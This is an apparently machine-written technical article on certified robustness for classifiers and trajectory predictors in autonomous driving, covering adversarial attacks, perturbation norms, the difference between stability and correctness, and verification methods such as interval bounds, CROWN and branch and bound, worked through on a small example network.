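# Certified robustness for classifiers and trajectory predictors in autonomous driving

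## What a certificate on a prediction guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output keeps a stated property for every input within a stated distance of the observed one. For example, it can prove that a road-sign classifier still returns "stop", or that a pedestrian's predicted position stays inside a specified box. Such proofs matter in automated driving because a vehicle never has exact inputs. Sensors measure the positions of other road users with some error, detection and tracking software adds more, and an attacker could add error on purpose.

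### Classifiers and trajectory predictors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score $F_i(x)$ for each class $i$ from an input $x$ (for a photograph, the list of its pixel values) and returns the class with the largest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network return the wrong class, and that the same change could fool a different network trained on different images. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known example, an image of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after faint noise is added. Networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

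*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given a model $f$, a distance $d$ between inputs and a small number $\varepsilon$, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne f(x)$. Other papers compare $f(x')$ with the true class instead of with $f(x)$, and this difference causes a good deal of later confusion.

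A trajectory predictor takes a road user's recent positions and returns predicted future positions. In the standard set-up for pedestrians, which *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) follows, the model receives 8 positions at 0.4-second steps and returns the next 12, so the input covers 3.2 seconds and the output covers 4.8. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) uses 9 past positions to predict 12. Each position has two coordinates, so its predictor maps 18 numbers to 24.

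The 4.8-second horizon is a convention. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses 2.4 seconds and describes this as a modelling choice, not a safety threshold. A car at 50 km/h covers about 67 metres in 4.8 seconds and 33 metres in 2.4 seconds.

Researchers score these models by distance. With $\hat p_t$ for the predicted position at step $t$ and $p_t$ for the true one, the average and final displacement errors of a single 12-step prediction are

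$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{12}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_{12} - p_{12}\rVert .$$

*Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) lists errors for nine predictors on the ETH scene, a widely used set of recordings. Their average displacement errors (ADEs) range from 0.55 to 1.04 metres, and their final displacement errors (FDEs) from 0.85 to 2.07 metres. Papers often report a more lenient version of these metrics, in which the model returns several futures and only the one closest to the true path counts. A moving car can't select that future because the true path isn't known yet.

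Trajectory predictors have adversarial examples too. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), minor changes to the observed tracks raised the prediction error by around 150%.

### The formal statement

One implication covers both kinds of model. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

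Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the perturbation set, meaning all the altered inputs the certificate covers, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of acceptable outputs. Usually $\mathcal{X}$ contains every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed input $x_0$.

If a classifier returned class $i^*$ on $x_0$, its output on $x$ is acceptable when $F_{i^*}(x) > F_j(x)$ for every other class $j$. When this holds throughout the perturbation set, the scores may change but the class stays the same. A numerical predictor's output nearly always changes slightly with its input, so its certificate instead gives limits, called certified bounds, such that $l_k \le f_k(x) \le u_k$ for each output coordinate $k$. Twelve future positions need 24 pairs of limits, two for each position, which form a rectangle around it.

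Some methods take $\varepsilon$ as given and try to prove the implication for it. Others return the certified radius, which is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which they can prove the implication. An engineer can also find a radius with the first kind of method by running a binary search over $\varepsilon$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier is easy to certify, because anyone can calculate exactly how far an input lies from the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

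### Testing by attack

The alternative to proof is to search for failures with a program called an attack. The attack starts from an observed input and makes small changes in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, which it calculates from the model's gradient. It keeps the total change within the allowed distance.

Bahari and colleagues searched for small input changes that increase the error of EqMotion, a pedestrian predictor. They limited the total change across all observed coordinates to a Euclidean norm of 0.1 metres, or about 3.3 centimetres at each of nine positions if spread evenly. The average final displacement error (FDE) rose from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. A better search might find a larger error, so 1.73 is only a lower limit on the worst case. They also built a certifiable version of EqMotion by randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the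 input and combines the outputs. For that version they obtained an upper limit of 1.87 metres, which also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The two limits apply to different models, so they don't bracket a single quantity.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They examined nine defences without proofs from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for instance with a rounding step or added randomness. This stalled the programs searching for adversarial examples, and the evaluators mistook the failed searches for robustness, although the adversarial examples still existed. With new attacks that approximated the missing gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven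 completely, leaving accuracies between 0 and 9%, and the seventh in part. Their attacks stayed within the distances for which the original papers had claimed security.

Other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences that had already been tested against attacks tailored to them. As late as 2024, a top security conference accepted a defence named Sabre whose evaluation code contained a bug. Correcting one line raised the attack's success rate to 100%, according to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in another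 defence and warned that running the standard testing tools is not sufficient.

A defence without a proof can still be useful. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs, kept 47% accuracy in the ICLR study, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing to invalidate its claims. It may well be robust, but the 47% doesn't show how much accuracy would remain under a better attack. The same limit applies to the countermeasures in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, which reduced the error by 28% under the attacks tried.

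### Stable, correct and covered

Suppose a pedestrian stands still at a kerb for 3.2 seconds, and the predictor returns twelve positions for the next 4.8 seconds, all at the kerb. A certificate guarantees that any change to the observed track of up to 10 centimetres in total leaves all twelve positions within 30 centimetres of where she is standing. She waits for two more time steps, then crosses at half a metre per step, an ordinary walking pace. The certificate still holds, but she ends 5 metres into the road, so the final displacement error (FDE) is 5 metres and the average displacement error (ADE) is about 2.3 metres.

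The certificate was true when the system issued it and is still true. Measurement error did not cause the miss, since the model would have predicted the same or nearly the same kerbside positions from perfect sensor data.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) opens with a pedestrian who is about to cross. A small disturbance in the recorded track leads the vehicle to predict that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. Certified bounds around a correct prediction rule out this failure if they are narrow enough, but they don't help when the prediction was already wrong without the disturbance. Even a useless program that returns the same twelve coordinates for every track has certified bounds of zero width.

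A certificate on a prediction guarantees stability, meaning that $f(x') \in [l,u]$ for all $x'$ in the perturbation set. Stability depends on the model and the input, so the vehicle can establish it before the predicted motion happens. Correctness means that $\lVert f(x) - y\rVert \le s$ for a true path $y$ and a tolerance $s$, so certifying it would require knowing the true path at the moment of prediction. Brau and colleagues note that when a classifier is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees only that it remains so throughout the neighbourhood.

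Researchers combine certificates with checks of correctness on recorded data, where the true outcomes are known. Certified accuracy, the standard score for classifiers, is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. The score applies to other streets only to the extent that they resemble the test set. Zhang and colleagues go further and include correctness in their definition of robustness, which requires the outputs to stay within a set distance of the true path. That distance is 2 metres in their main experiments on pedestrian data recorded in metres. Their algorithm therefore takes the true future path as an input, which is reasonable for evaluating predictors afterwards, but a vehicle on the road can't run it because that path isn't yet known.

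A coverage guarantee states that a region $C(x)$ contains the true outcome with a given probability, for example $P(y \in C(x)) \ge 0.9$. Conformal prediction gives such guarantees by setting the size of the region from a model's errors on earlier data. As Bahari and colleagues note, the guarantee depends on the distribution of that data, whereas certified bounds hold for any input noise within the radius. People probably confuse the two because both are drawn as a shape around a predicted path. The pedestrian who steps off the kerb leaves the certified bounds without contradicting them. She may also leave a 90% coverage region, since the guarantee allows for one miss in ten.

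### Soundness, completeness and confidence

These guarantees depend on the proof being correct. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions, by which a verification method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

Suppose the specification allows the predicted position to drift by at most 50 centimetres, and the real worst case is 45. A method that overestimates the drift as 55 centimetres cannot certify the prediction, even though it meets the specification. If the real worst case is 55 and the method calculates 45, it issues a false certificate, and the planner relies on a limit that the drift can exceed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. Complete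 methods require a lot of computation for neural networks, so most current work keeps soundness and lets the method return "unknown".

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that an attack search becomes complete if it reports "robust" whenever it finds no failure, because it can't find an adversarial example where none exists. But it isn't sound, because it can miss examples that do exist, which is the problem with the broken defences. Szász and colleagues' main result is that methods that are sound for exact arithmetic may not be sound for the network as it runs on real hardware, where values are rounded and the order of operations varies. Programming errors can also undermine soundness, the problem that *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses.

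Some certificates are deterministic, so they are always correct if the method is sound and the program is correct. Others rest on random samples and can be wrong by chance. Zhang and colleagues run a predictor on 10,000 noisy copies of each input in their main experiments and set the significance level at 0.001, which gives 99.9% confidence. This means that an unlucky draw of noisy copies yields a radius larger than the true one at most one time in a thousand. A correct certificate still covers every perturbation within its radius, not just 99.9% of them. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses the term "probably sound" for methods of this sort.

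Whether 99.9% is enough depends on how many certificates a system issues. One every 0.4 seconds for a single pedestrian makes 9,000 an hour, of which up to nine can be false on average. The 1.87 metres that Bahari and colleagues call guaranteed also has some sampling error, because it is estimated from 100 noisy copies per prediction.

Engineers first specify the perturbation set and the property to certify. For the pedestrian at the kerb, these are a limit on tracking error and a limit on how far the predicted positions may drift. They then run the certification method, which returns bounds or a radius, or fails to return either. Next they test the result with attacks aimed at the certified model, since a single counterexample inside the perturbation set shows that the certificate is false. The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, can then use the bounds, with a separate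 allowance for predictions that are stable but wrong.

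## Choosing the perturbations and the property to certify

Later steps in certification cannot correct a bad choice of perturbation set or property. A certificate gives no guarantee outside its perturbation set, so a proof that covers tracking errors of up to 3 centimetres is of little use in a vehicle whose tracker is often wrong by 20 centimetres. The certified property matters just as much, because a 5-metre bound on a pedestrian's predicted position is easy to prove but useless to a planner.

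### Three distances

Write the change to an input as a list of $d$ numbers, $\delta = x' - x$. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of three ways:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_k|\delta_k|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\delta_k^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_0=\text{the number of } k \text{ with } \delta_k\neq 0 .$$

The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change. The L0 distance counts how many numbers changed, by any amount.

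In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an L-infinity limit of 0.1 lets all 784 pixels lighten or darken by up to 0.1, like faint noise. An L2 limit of 1 lets one pixel flip from black to white, or every pixel change by about 0.036. An L0 limit of 5 lets any five pixels take any value, like specks of dirt on a lens.

L0 limits are hard to certify because the proof has to cover every set of pixels that could be changed. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels in a 28-by-28 image. Its verifier avoids checking the sets one by one. At five pixels, it certified 87% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, against 42.5% for the best earlier tool. The test images were no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than a camera frame of a street.

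A track consists of coordinates in metres. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 metres allows every coordinate of every position to be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, while an L2 limit bounds the combined error across all positions. For L0, it makes sense to count positions instead of coordinates, so that a limit of 1 describes a tracker that mistakes one pedestrian for another at a single time step. A nine-step track has only nine single positions and 36 pairs, so the number of combinations is no longer a problem. However, an L0 certificate for a track also needs a cap on how far the altered positions can move, because a misplaced position can be any distance away, whereas a pixel can't go beyond black or white.

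### Converting a radius

For any change to $d$ numbers,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

Nine two-dimensional positions give $d = 18$ coordinates. The L2 radius of 0.1 metres that Bahari and colleagues use allows each position to move 3.3 centimetres if the change is spread evenly. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 metres allows changes with an L2 length of up to $0.1\sqrt{18}$, or about 0.42 metres, so two papers can both report a radius of 0.1 when one covers changes about four times as long as the other.

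Spreading the perturbation evenly across the observed positions understates how much error an L2 radius allows. Suppose a simple predictor calculates velocity from the last two observed positions and continues in a straight line for 12 steps. If the last position is wrong by $e_0$ and the one before it by $e_{-1}$, the final prediction moves by $13e_0 - 12e_{-1}$. Shifting all nine positions by 3.3 centimetres in the same direction therefore moves the final prediction by 3.3 centimetres. But if the whole 0.1-metre L2 perturbation is applied to the last two positions in opposite directions, about 7 centimetres each, the final prediction moves by $0.1\sqrt{13^2+12^2}$, or 1.77 metres.

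Neural networks seem to share this tendency, though they don't extrapolate in quite the same way. In *TRAJPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each observed coordinate affected the error of four pedestrian predictors in one scene. Steps closer to the present tended to matter most. But all three distances weight an error in the oldest position the same as an error in the newest.

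Most predictors also read the tracks of neighbouring road users, and the radius then has to stretch further. In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues define robustness with a separate radius $r$ for each road user, but their theorem limits the L2 length $R$ of all the changes together. If a pedestrian and $N$ neighbours are all disturbed equally, then $(N+1)r^2 = R^2$, so each gets

$$r = \frac{R}{\sqrt{N+1}} .$$

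With three neighbours, a joint radius of 0.1 metres leaves 5 centimetres per person, or 1.7 centimetres per position. In a crowd of 25, it leaves 2 centimetres per person. Perturbing every track instead of one also widens the bounds. In Bahari and colleagues' measurements, the distance from the centre of the final-step box to a corner grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

### Errors from detection and tracking

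If the purpose is to cover ordinary perception errors, the radius should come from measurements of those errors. Bahari and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf detector and tracker on nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings. They plotted a scene in which errors in the track, without any attacker, moved the pedestrian prediction far from the one based on the true positions. They say the application's requirements should determine the radius, and use 0.1 metres throughout their experiments, but one scene is not enough to tell whether that radius covers ordinary perception errors.

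Some errors may be much larger, though the evidence is indirect. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *AdvDO* that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². Errors in the recorded positions are the likely cause. If acceleration is calculated from three successive positions, recorded half a second apart, overstating it by 10 m/s² requires errors of about 0.6 metres in all three, in alternating directions. This is the highest value in a large dataset, so it reveals little about the typical error.

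A better figure comes from running the vehicle's own detector and tracker on recordings with known true positions and measuring the length of the error over the whole track, which is the quantity an L2 certificate limits. An average error per position can mislead. If every coordinate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\tau$, the L2 length over 18 coordinates is typically about $4.2\tau$ and stays below $5.9\tau$ for 99% of tracks. A radius of 0.1 metres then covers 99% of tracks only if $\tau$ is at most 1.7 centimetres. If $\tau$ is 10 centimetres, the radius must be 0.59 metres. Real errors aren't independent, because several successive positions shift the same way when a pedestrian is partly hidden or a camera is badly calibrated, so measured lengths should replace this formula wherever they exist.

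### Attacks on trajectory predictors

Researchers who study attacks base their perturbation limits on real driving conditions. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* lets each observed position move by up to 1 metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre of room on each side. The attacker is another driver who follows a slightly altered path. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's averages.

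In 62% of these attacks, the prediction deviated by more than half a lane width, enough to make a car driving straight appear to change lanes. On one urban dataset, attacks within the 1-metre limit raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 239%, and attacks within a 0.2-metre limit raised it by 86%.

Cao and colleagues objected that limits based on dataset statistics permit impossible driving, since some of the recorded accelerations are impossible. In AdvDO, they instead perturbed the acceleration and curvature of the path and used a vehicle model to calculate the resulting trajectory. The attacks raised prediction error by more than 50% and, in simulation, made the automated vehicle leave the road or hit other cars.

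Both studies date from 2022. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, kept the idea of altering the controls and added a condition on what the attacker does next. Their vehicle model updates the speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ at each time step $\Delta t$ by

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t,$$

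and then moves the car a distance $v_{t+1}\Delta t$ along the new heading. The acceleration $a$ may differ from the recorded one by up to 2 m/s², and the curvature $\kappa$ by up to 0.05 per metre. A further limit keeps the observed positions within 0.9 metres of the recording.

The attacker's future path must also stay close to the recorded one. Otherwise, the altered approach might leave a car unable to make the left turn it made in the recording. A prediction that it won't turn would then be correct but would count as an error when compared with the recording.

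Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.115 metres on 1,024 unaltered left turns from a driving simulator. Attacks that moved the positions freely within the 0.9-metre limit raised the ADE to 4.05 metres, but the altered tracks needed an average acceleration of 53 m/s², over five times that of gravity. Attacks that altered the controls instead raised it to 1.03 metres, and only to 0.25 metres when the future path was also limited. Under the same limits, an attack aimed at the final position raised it to 0.58 metres. Most of the apparent weakness therefore came from tracks that no car could drive.

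That is a good reason to use a smaller perturbation set when the threat is a hostile driver, but not when it is sensor error. At ten positions per second, an error of 10 centimetres in a single position implies a false acceleration of 20 m/s². A certificate against measurement error has to cover such jagged tracks, unless the software smooths them first. Schumann and colleagues had to smooth even the simulator's coordinates because they were noisy.

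Drivable attacks can also cause large prediction errors. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested them with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. On recordings from German roundabouts, attacks within the smallest limit raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. The ADE of another predictor, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres under the same limit, and to 0.75 at 1 metre. The size of the disturbance alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Trajectron++ was the more accurate predictor on clean data but was much less stable under attack.

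The table gives the limits from these studies on one scale. TrajPAC, the verification tool in the 2023 study of pedestrian predictors, uses an L-infinity radius of 0.03 metres.

| Study | Limit on the change | Observed positions | Largest L2 length for one road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahari and colleagues | 0.1 m, L2, whole track | 9 | 0.10 m |
| Zhang and colleagues (TrajPAC) | 0.03 m per coordinate | 8 | 0.12 m |
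| *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, strict limit | 0.2 m per position | 6 | 0.49 m |
| The same study, default limit | 1 m per position | 6 | 2.45 m |
| Schumann and colleagues (2025) | 0.9 m per position | 12 | 3.12 m |

Attacks seldom use the full allowance. The 2025 attack that reached an ADE of 0.25 metres moved the observed positions by 5.4 centimetres on average, which gives an average L2 length of at least 0.19 metres over 12 positions. That is still nearly twice the 0.1-metre radius that Bahari and colleagues certify. The comparison is rough, because the attacks involve cars and the certificates involve pedestrians, who have no lane to stay in. Even so, an engineer shouldn't assume that a certificate of that radius rules out the published attacks.

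### The output property

A classifier's certificate guarantees that the predicted class does not change under the chosen perturbations, so engineers have little choice about which property to certify. For a trajectory predictor, they can certify either that the predicted trajectory shifts by no more than a set bound or that its error stays below a safety distance.

Zhang and colleagues gave both a formal definition in the TrajPAC study. Let $g(X)$ be the set of futures that a model may return for the tracks $X$, let $\hat X$ be the undisturbed tracks and $Y_{\text{true}}$ the path the pedestrian goes on to take, and let $D$ be a distance between two paths. A model has label robustness at $\hat X$ if, for every $X$ in the perturbation set,

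$$D(Y, Y_{\text{true}}) \le s \quad \text{for every } Y \in g(X).$$

It has pure robustness if, for every $X$ in the perturbation set,

$$\text{every } Y \in g(X) \text{ has some } \hat Y \in g(\hat X) \text{ with } D(Y,\hat Y) \le s .$$

They used the ADE as $D$, with $s$ set to 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness.

Label robustness requires the prediction to be correct, which a vehicle can't check while driving. Pure robustness is a form of stability, and evaluating it requires only the model and the observed tracks. The observed tracks already contain tracker errors, but if the radius is large enough to cover those errors, the exact track lies inside the perturbation set, and the certificate covers the prediction the model would have made from it.

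For a model with a single prediction, the triangle inequality connects the two definitions:

$$D(Y,Y_{\text{true}}) \le D(Y,\hat Y) + D(\hat Y,Y_{\text{true}}).$$

If the certified shift is at most 0.5 metres and the undisturbed prediction is wrong by 0.4 metres, the disturbed prediction is wrong by at most 0.9 metres. A vehicle can certify the shift as it drives, but the error of the undisturbed prediction can only be estimated from earlier recordings, so any claim about the total error is statistical.

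Averaging over steps can hide large errors at individual steps. An ADE limit of 0.5 metres over 12 steps permits a shift that grows steadily to 0.92 metres at the last step, or even eleven perfect positions and a final one that is 6 metres off. Separate limits for each step are more useful because a planner needs the pedestrian's position at the moment the car passes.

Pure robustness also requires only that every future predicted after a disturbance be close to one of the original futures. Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian at the kerb will either wait or cross, and a small disturbance removes the dangerous crossing future. The definition is still satisfied, because the waiting future has a close partner among the original two. For planning, the definition should also require that every original future keep a close partner. The TrajPAC experiments used a more lenient test than the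 definition, measuring the distance for only the closest of 20 sampled futures rather than for every one.

A hostile driver can benefit from a stable prediction. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues devised an attack that alters the approach by only 2 to 3 centimetres per position on average, so that the predictor still expects a harmless turn. The attacker then drives a slightly different path. In 72% of cases, that path led to a collision with the automated vehicle, which had 1.2 seconds or less to react. A certificate of bounded shift could hold throughout, since the prediction hardly moves. The error appears only when the prediction is compared with the path the attacker actually drives, and the recording that label robustness would use doesn't contain that path.

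### Disturbances that no distance describes well

Light fog might raise the brightness of every pixel in the 28-by-28 image by 0.2. The picture remains readable, but the change has an L2 length of 5.6. A radius of 5.6 would also cover images with any 31 pixels turned from black to white, which is enough to redraw one digit as another, so no classifier should keep its answer across the whole radius. Certifying the answer for every uniform brightness change between −0.2 and 0.2 is more sensible, and varies one number instead of 784. This works only to the extent that a uniform brightness change resembles the effect of real weather, and no formula that simple describes glare or raindrops on a lens.

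Occlusion is a different problem because it removes positions from the input. When a parked van hides a pedestrian for part of the observed time, the L2 distance between the complete and incomplete tracks is undefined. With up to two of nine positions missing, the track has 46 possible versions, including the complete one. An engineer can run the predictor on all 46 and compare the outputs, which is a proof by exhaustion as long as the remaining positions are exact. If those positions may contain measurement error, each version needs its own certificate.

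When two pedestrians pass each other, a tracker may swap their identities. If the swap makes each of the last four positions wrong by 1 metre, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 2 metres. A ball of that radius contains so many different tracks that the certified bounds would be too wide to use. Running the predictor on both possible assignments is more informative. If the tracker loses a pedestrian altogether, the predictor has no input for that pedestrian, so certifying the predictor doesn't help.

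An unfamiliar vehicle is a new input rather than an altered version of another one. If the training data include nothing that moves like a horse-drawn carriage, the predictor's output for one may be stable but wrong. Ordinary manoeuvres can also be missing from the training data. In the 2025 attack study's simulator recordings, drivers either turn left or wait. A model trained only on these recordings would have had trouble with any other behaviour, so Schumann and colleagues also trained Trajectron++ on nuScenes. A larger radius would not have solved this problem, which requires more varied training data and a separate check to detect road users unlike those in the data.

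## Proving that a classifier's answer cannot change

To prove that a classifier's answer cannot change, verification software uses the network's weights to calculate how far the scores can move over the whole perturbation set. The set contains infinitely many inputs, so the software computes bounds on each quantity. A network with two inputs is enough to show the main methods. The method that needs the least computation fails to prove the property for this network, even though the property is true.

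### A network small enough to check by hand

The network has two hidden units and two classes, A and B. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and applies the ReLU function, $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 2,\qquad z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2,$$
$$a_1=\text{ReLU}(z_1),\qquad a_2=\text{ReLU}(z_2),\qquad F_A = a_1 + 1,\qquad F_B = a_2 .$$

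At the observed input $(0,0)$, the weighted sums are 2 and 0, so class A scores 3 and class B scores 0. The perturbation set is an L-infinity ball of radius 1, which lets each input take any value from −1 to 1. The classifier's answer is A throughout this set because the margin $F_A - F_B$ stays above zero. The smallest margin is 1, which occurs, for example, at $(0,-1)$, where A scores 2 and B scores 1.

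Interval bound propagation tries to prove this by replacing every number in the network with a range. The sum $z_1$ ranges from −1, when both inputs are −1, to 5, when both are 1. The sum $z_2$ ranges from −3 to 3. After the ReLU functions, $a_1$ lies between 0 and 5 and $a_2$ between 0 and 3, so $F_A$ lies between 1 and 6 and $F_B$ between 0 and 3. The worst combination is a score of 1 for A and 3 for B, which gives a margin of −2, so the method returns "unknown".

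No input produces that combination, because $F_A$ falls to 1 only when $x_1$ is −0.5 or lower, while $F_B$ reaches 3 only when $x_1$ is 1. The intervals bound each number separately and don't capture that both scores depend on the same input. But calculating them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each quantity with a formula in $x_1$ and $x_2$. A ReLU function has a bend at zero, so no single linear formula describes it. But when $z$ lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, two straight lines enclose it:

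$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The margin is small when $a_1$ is small and $a_2$ is large, so the proof needs a lower line for $a_1$ and an upper line for $a_2$. With $\alpha=1$, the lower line is $a_1\ge z_1$. The limits −3 and 3 give the upper line $a_2\le 0.5z_2+1.5$. Substituting both,

$$F_A-F_B \;\ge\; z_1 + 1 - 0.5z_2 - 1.5 \;=\; x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1.5 .$$

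Half of the effect of $x_1$ has cancelled, which can't happen with intervals. The formula's lowest value on the perturbation set is −1, at $(-1,-1)$, which is better than −2 but still doesn't prove the property.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, does the same in deep networks. It starts from the margin and works back one layer at a time, replacing each ReLU function with a line until the bound depends only on the inputs. A refinement called α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes. With $\alpha=0.5$, the terms in $x_1$ cancel and the bound becomes $x_2+0.5$, which is never below −0.5. No other slope gives a higher minimum on this network, so linear bounds alone can't show whether the classifier's answer can change.

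The same method works for other distances. The lowest value of a linear formula with coefficients $w$ over an L2 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is its value at the centre minus $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. For changes to a few pixels, Deng and colleagues add up the largest effects that individual pixels can have on the formula.

### Branch and bound

The approximation enters only at ReLU units whose limits have opposite signs. A unit that is always positive passes its input through unchanged, and a unit that is always negative returns zero. Branch and bound therefore picks an undecided unit and treats the two possibilities separately. For the second unit:

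- If $z_2\ge 0$, then $a_2=z_2$, and the margin is at least $z_1+1-z_2 = 2x_2+3$, which is never below 1.
- If $z_2\le 0$, then $a_2=0$, and the margin is $a_1+1$, which is also never below 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the answer is A throughout the perturbation set.

The choice of which unit to split matters, because splitting the first would leave the case $z_1\ge0$ with the old bound of −1. β-CROWN, a version of CROWN for branch and bound, adds the condition $z_1\ge0$ to the calculation. This excludes the corner $(-1,-1)$ and raises the bound to −0.5, but the verifier would still have to split the second unit.

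In a larger network, the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest. A case with no undecided units left is a linear problem that the verifier can solve exactly. Given enough time, the method therefore finds either a proof or a counterexample, so it is complete, apart from rounding errors.

Repeating the calculations for other radii shows how much each step adds. The certified radius is the value that the radius must stay below.

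| Method | Lowest margin proven at radius 1 | Certified L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| One split on the second unit | 1 | 1.5 |

At $(0,-1.5)$ the two classes tie, so no sound method can certify more than 1.5. Intervals certify only a third of that.

### Why exact verification can take so long

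Each split can double the number of cases. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases, and 300 can produce more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in general, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by showing that an exact verifier could solve logic problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.

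One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list holds. An example of a clause is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3)$ equals 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of one such unit per clause is zero only if every clause holds. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network adds $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches zero is then the same as proving that no assignment satisfies every clause.

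VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with known answers, mainly to detect bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many inputs are easy, so run time is hard to predict. On six image classifiers in the 2026 competition, the same verifier returned an answer for some inputs within 10 seconds and had none for others after 1,000 seconds.

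A common way to save time is to try fast methods first. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) starts with a fast linear method and runs a slower, tighter one only on inputs that the first could not certify. On handwritten digits, verification took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow method alone. The share of certified inputs also rose from 22% to 36%, partly because the slow method failed to converge on some inputs. Combining the methods doesn't make the results less reliable, because both are sound and a positive result from either is a valid proof.

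### What current tools can verify

At VNN-COMP, all tools run on rented machines that cost the same. The most popular machine has one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each problem, often around 100 seconds.

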